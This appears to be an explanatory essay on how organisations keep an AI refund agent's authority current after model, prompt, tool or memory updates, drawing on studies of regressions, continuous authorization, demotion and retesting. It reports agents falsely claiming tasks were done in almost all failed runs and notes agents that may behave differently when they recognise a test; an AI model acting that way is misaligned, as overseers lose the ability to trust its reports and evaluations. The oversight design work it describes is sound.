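Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a right answer that becomes wrong after a model update. They tried to predict these flips using signals such as the new model's confidence, and found that no signal worked best for every task and update. Their models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more predictable. But a retailer cannot safely replace a retest with a check of only the cases where the new model seems unsure.

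An update that fixes ten decisions and breaks ten others leaves the error rate unchanged and could easily pass the 628-case test. It can still cause trouble if the retailer designed its safeguards around the old mistakes. For example, staff may read every complaint about one brand because the old model misread its warranty, while the new model misreads the warranty of another brand whose complaints nobody checks.

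*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that a provider can update the model behind some names without changing the name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT-5 under such a name, run through OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025 with 14 conversation openings from a benchmark that had tested it in August. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as challenging them. By October the proportions had reversed. This update was an improvement, but a business using that name would still have had an untested agent.

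Instructions and settings can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made it forget its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, they looked like a vague general decline, and at first Anthropic could not reproduce the problems.

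*AgentEval* (2026) describes a team that found a fault more quickly. The team had replaced a structured instruction in a customer-service agent with a looser one, and the agent got worse at looking up accounts, which affected later steps. Because the team was scoring each step separately, it found the fault and restored the old instruction within hours.

An agent can also fail by relying on memories of how its tools worked before they changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a simple calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without announcing it, such as whether a priority of 1 meant "highest" or "lowest". When the documentation did not explain what the numbers meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no earlier experience, 100% of the time with experience that was still correct, and 23% of the time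 with outdated experience.

Even with better documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26–49% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, compared with 88–100% for newcomers. These agents failed because they repeated what had worked before without looking anything up, and they reported the task as done in 347 of their 348 failed runs. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the stored result afterwards did help, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

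If the retailer's payment system switched from pounds to pence, an agent that still entered amounts in pounds could send a customer 30p instead of £30 and report the refund as complete. Nobody would have changed the agent, but its sign-off would no longer be a good guide to its work.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026), Shajari, an independent researcher in Canada, proposes software that recalculates an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority changes.

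1. The software records the current state, which includes the agent's configuration and the conditions it works in.
2. It checks whether each piece of evidence is valid, meaning genuine and not expired, and whether it is applicable, meaning that the conditions under which someone collected it still hold. Evidence must pass both checks to count.
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, for example that the agent gets fewer than 1% of small refunds wrong.
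4. It applies the organisation's policy, which sets how much authority those claims justify.
5. It keeps the result below a ceiling that a responsible person has set. Better evidence can raise the agent's authority towards the ceiling but never past it.
6. If the agent's authority has changed in any way, the software adds one to a version number.

In slightly simplified notation, the usable evidence *E*\* at time *t* is the part of all the evidence *E* that passes both checks against the current state *X*ₜ:

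*E*\*ₜ = {*e* in *E* : Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)}

The agent's present authority is then a function of the ceiling, the current state, the usable evidence, the claims it supports and the policy.

The most useful part of the proposal is its distinction between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies. The record of 628 refunds remains genuine after the model changes, but it describes the old model. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent has not changed, for example when a product recall begins.

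The version number is used to check actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. Before it goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. The software that controls the final step compares the two numbers and blocks the order, even though nobody has edited the policy or cancelled the order. If the rules allow another attempt, the order needs complete approval under version 42.

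The same thing could happen in the refund agent's two-hour payment queue. Suppose staff find a fault at eleven o'clock and lower the limit from £50 to £20, while a £45 refund from half past ten is still waiting. With version numbers, the payment system would automatically refuse that refund. It would also refuse a £10 refund from the same time, because Shajari's version number covers all of the agent's authority. Software could approve the £10 refund again almost at once.

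Shajari tested the proposal in one field, using a trading program and a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions covered by the agent's evaluation, the program cut the maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew permission to trade live. The version number went from 1 to 2, and the program then refused an order approved under version 1. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority under version 3. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

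The tests show that the program follows its rules, at least in the situations Shajari chose. Shajari also wrote the rules and the program, and has applied for patents on related ideas. The tests fed each change to the program directly, so they do not show that a monitor would have detected it. The program could match evidence to the conditions it depended on only because the trading profile listed them. With a real broker, conditions could also change between the last check and the trade. The tests covered the loss and recovery of authority but not gradual promotion, and they did not compare the program with other well-built systems.

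Shajari also acknowledges a deeper problem that the proposal does not yet address. Evidence can be valid and applicable but still misleading if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Demotion, expiry and suspension

Automatic demotion, as in the Digital Apprentice scheme, costs little when it is mistaken. If five errors in the weekly sample of 160 small refunds trigger it, an agent with a normal error rate of 1% would be demoted by mistake about once a year, and a week back at the approval stage would waste about £400 of staff time. If the error rate had really risen to 5%, the agent would make 64 extra mistakes a week, costing £1,600 at £25 each. It therefore makes sense to demote the agent first and investigate afterwards. But automatic demotion responds only to errors that somebody has found. Shajari also warns that an attacker could create evidence that makes an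 agent look bad in order to put it out of action.

A sign-off with an expiry date lapses even if nobody has noticed a problem. The pupil's provisional certificate works this way, ending 30 days after the practising period. If the refund agent's sign-off lasted three months, an unnoticed change could go untested for three months at most. The disadvantage is that good agents lose their permissions on the same day as bad ones, and a busy team may renew them without checking the agents' work. When the sign-off expires, the agent should drop to the approval stage instead of stopping, so that customers still get their refunds.

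A person can suspend the agent over a problem that no measurement covers, for example if the warehouse reports hundreds of empty boxes. But people hesitate to do this, particularly if they approved the agent themselves. Anyone on the refunds team should therefore be able to stop the agent, but only the people who sign off its work should be able to restart it.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for model updates. When the provider releases a new version, the organisation suspends the affected agent immediately, tests it again and reinstates it only if it passes. The organisation cannot exempt agents in the top two tiers. This is safe but disruptive, and it works only if the organisation knows about the update.

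*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design published by Amazon Web Services, combines several of these methods. Every agent, however well it did in tests, starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read and list records. Software scores its last 50 actions from 0 to 100 for accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. An agent must keep a high score throughout those 50 actions to be promoted, but it is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum. It needs a score of 96 to enter the top tier and can stay there until its score falls to 91, which prevents it from constantly moving up and down. An emergency stop blocks all its tools, typically within seconds.

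AWS describes what customers can build with its products but reports no results. Fifty actions are too few to justify the top tier, where people check the agent's work only afterwards, because an agent could complete all 50 without a fault and still have an error rate of nearly 6%. The design requires new tests after every change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools. A change to the model under the same name would not trigger those tests, although the test cases that AWS recommends mixing into live traffic might reveal it.

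### A barrister who returned to supervision

The Bar can also put a qualified barrister back under supervision. Legal Futures reported the case of one who had moved from criminal to family law. In May 2019, two days before a hearing, she went to the home her client shared with the opposing party, the client's husband. She discussed the proceedings with him without his lawyer present, and he later told the court that he had felt under pressure to withdraw his application. The judge would not let her take part in the hearing, which left her client without effective representation, and the court had to adjourn.

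A disciplinary tribunal found that she had acted out of concern for her client but had too little experience of the rules in family cases. It reprimanded her, fined her £2,000 and ordered her to shadow an experienced family practitioner for six months, an arrangement it compared to pupillage. The practitioner then had to send the Bar Standards Board a certificate of her competence.

She had been a barrister for about 18 years when she made the visit. In Shajari's terms, her experience in criminal law was valid evidence of competence but not fully applicable to her new work. The refund agent would be in a similar position if the retailer started using it for insurance claims. In her case, the problem became apparent only after the visit had done harm.

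The tribunal let her continue to take cases directly from members of the public during the six months. These cases made up most of her practice, so banning them would have come close to suspending her. The retailer can withdraw any of an agent's permissions, but staff must then do the work. A retailer that has dismissed its reviewers may be unable to demote its agent. It should keep enough trained staff to handle at least a few weeks with the agent at the approval stage.

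### Which changes need a fresh sign-off

A change should require a fresh sign-off if it could alter what the agent decides, writes or can do, or if the old evidence no longer covers the work. The agent should restart at the latest stage whose safeguards are still reliable after the change.

| Change | Where to restart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, announced or not | Observe | Reviewers may not notice a new model's mistakes as well as they noticed the old one's |
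| New instructions, or many new entries in memory | Act with approval | Reviewers know this model's usual mistakes, and the payment system still holds every payment |
| Change to the payment tool | Draft | The approval stage depends on the hold, which the payment manager must test again |
| New kind of case | Observe, for those cases only | Neither the agent nor its reviewers have a record on them |
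| New model for the AI supervisor | Act with approval, by staff | The old supervisor's catch rate no longer applies |
| Lower payment limit | No restart | The agent may do only part of what it could do before |

The service can continue while the new version starts again at the observe stage. The old version keeps paying refunds, and the new one writes its decisions to a log. This works only if the provider still offers the old version, which is a good reason to choose a provider that keeps fixed versions available. If the model has already changed without notice, staff will have to decide the cases themselves for a few days.

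Memory makes it harder to keep a sign-off valid because an agent that stores every case changes constantly. The retailer could hold new entries back and add them once a month, after a test. Automatic tests can help but make mistakes. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) evaluated a system that checks agents as they rewrite their own skills. Among 600 edits, half of them harmful, the system missed 11% of the harmful ones and wrongly reversed 8% of the rest.

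Small changes can also add up. Anthropic found that its instruction about length did harm when combined with other changes to the prompt. The retailer should therefore compare each new version with the last one somebody signed off, not with yesterday's.

### What a fast retest leaves out

Retesting an agent takes much less time and money than retesting a pupil. At 2,000 cases a week, a new run of 299 cases takes just over a day, and staff can review it in about ten hours, at a cost of £150. Repeating six months of pupillage in London costs about £13,000 in minimum income alone.

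The retailer can save more time by giving the old and new versions the same past cases and reading only those on which they disagree. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of this, the probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

*D* = Pr(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

If *D* is 3% over 1,600 past refunds, staff have 48 cases to read, which takes about an hour and a half. Some of those differences will be due to chance, which staff can check by running the old version a second time. *D* does not count changes that leave the outcome the same, such as when both versions pay a refund but only the new one also promises the customer a free replacement.

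When tests are easy to run, a team may keep trying new versions of the instructions until one passes by chance. Suppose the team writes twenty versions, all with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on a separate set of 299 cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team should test the version that passes on a second set of cases before anyone signs it off.

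A short run also misses rare cases. If one case in 1,000 involves a customer who has died, the retailer sees about two such cases a week, but a run of 299 cases has a 74% chance of including none. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set from changed conditions. The retailer could put every rare or difficult case it has seen into the fixed set.

Other faults depend on elapsed time or on how much history the agent has built up. Anthropic's memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product all missed it. A retest that ran 299 refunds one after another would also have missed it. Xu and colleagues found that outdated experience did more damage as agents accumulated more of it, so a retest that starts with an empty memory could miss that problem. The retailer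 should test the agent with a copy of its real memory and leave some cases open overnight.

Some harm takes weeks to appear, however many cases the agent handles in a day. Returned goods may not reach the warehouse for a fortnight. Customers wrongly refused a refund may not come back at Christmas, and a phrase that always gets a refund takes time to spread from the people who discover it. A pupil supervisor has six months, which is long enough to see how some of the pupil's early advice turned out. A fast retest is too short to show such delayed effects, so the refund agent should then return to monitoring with a limit of perhaps £20 and twice the usual sample of checks, at least until the first returned goods have arrived and been inspected.
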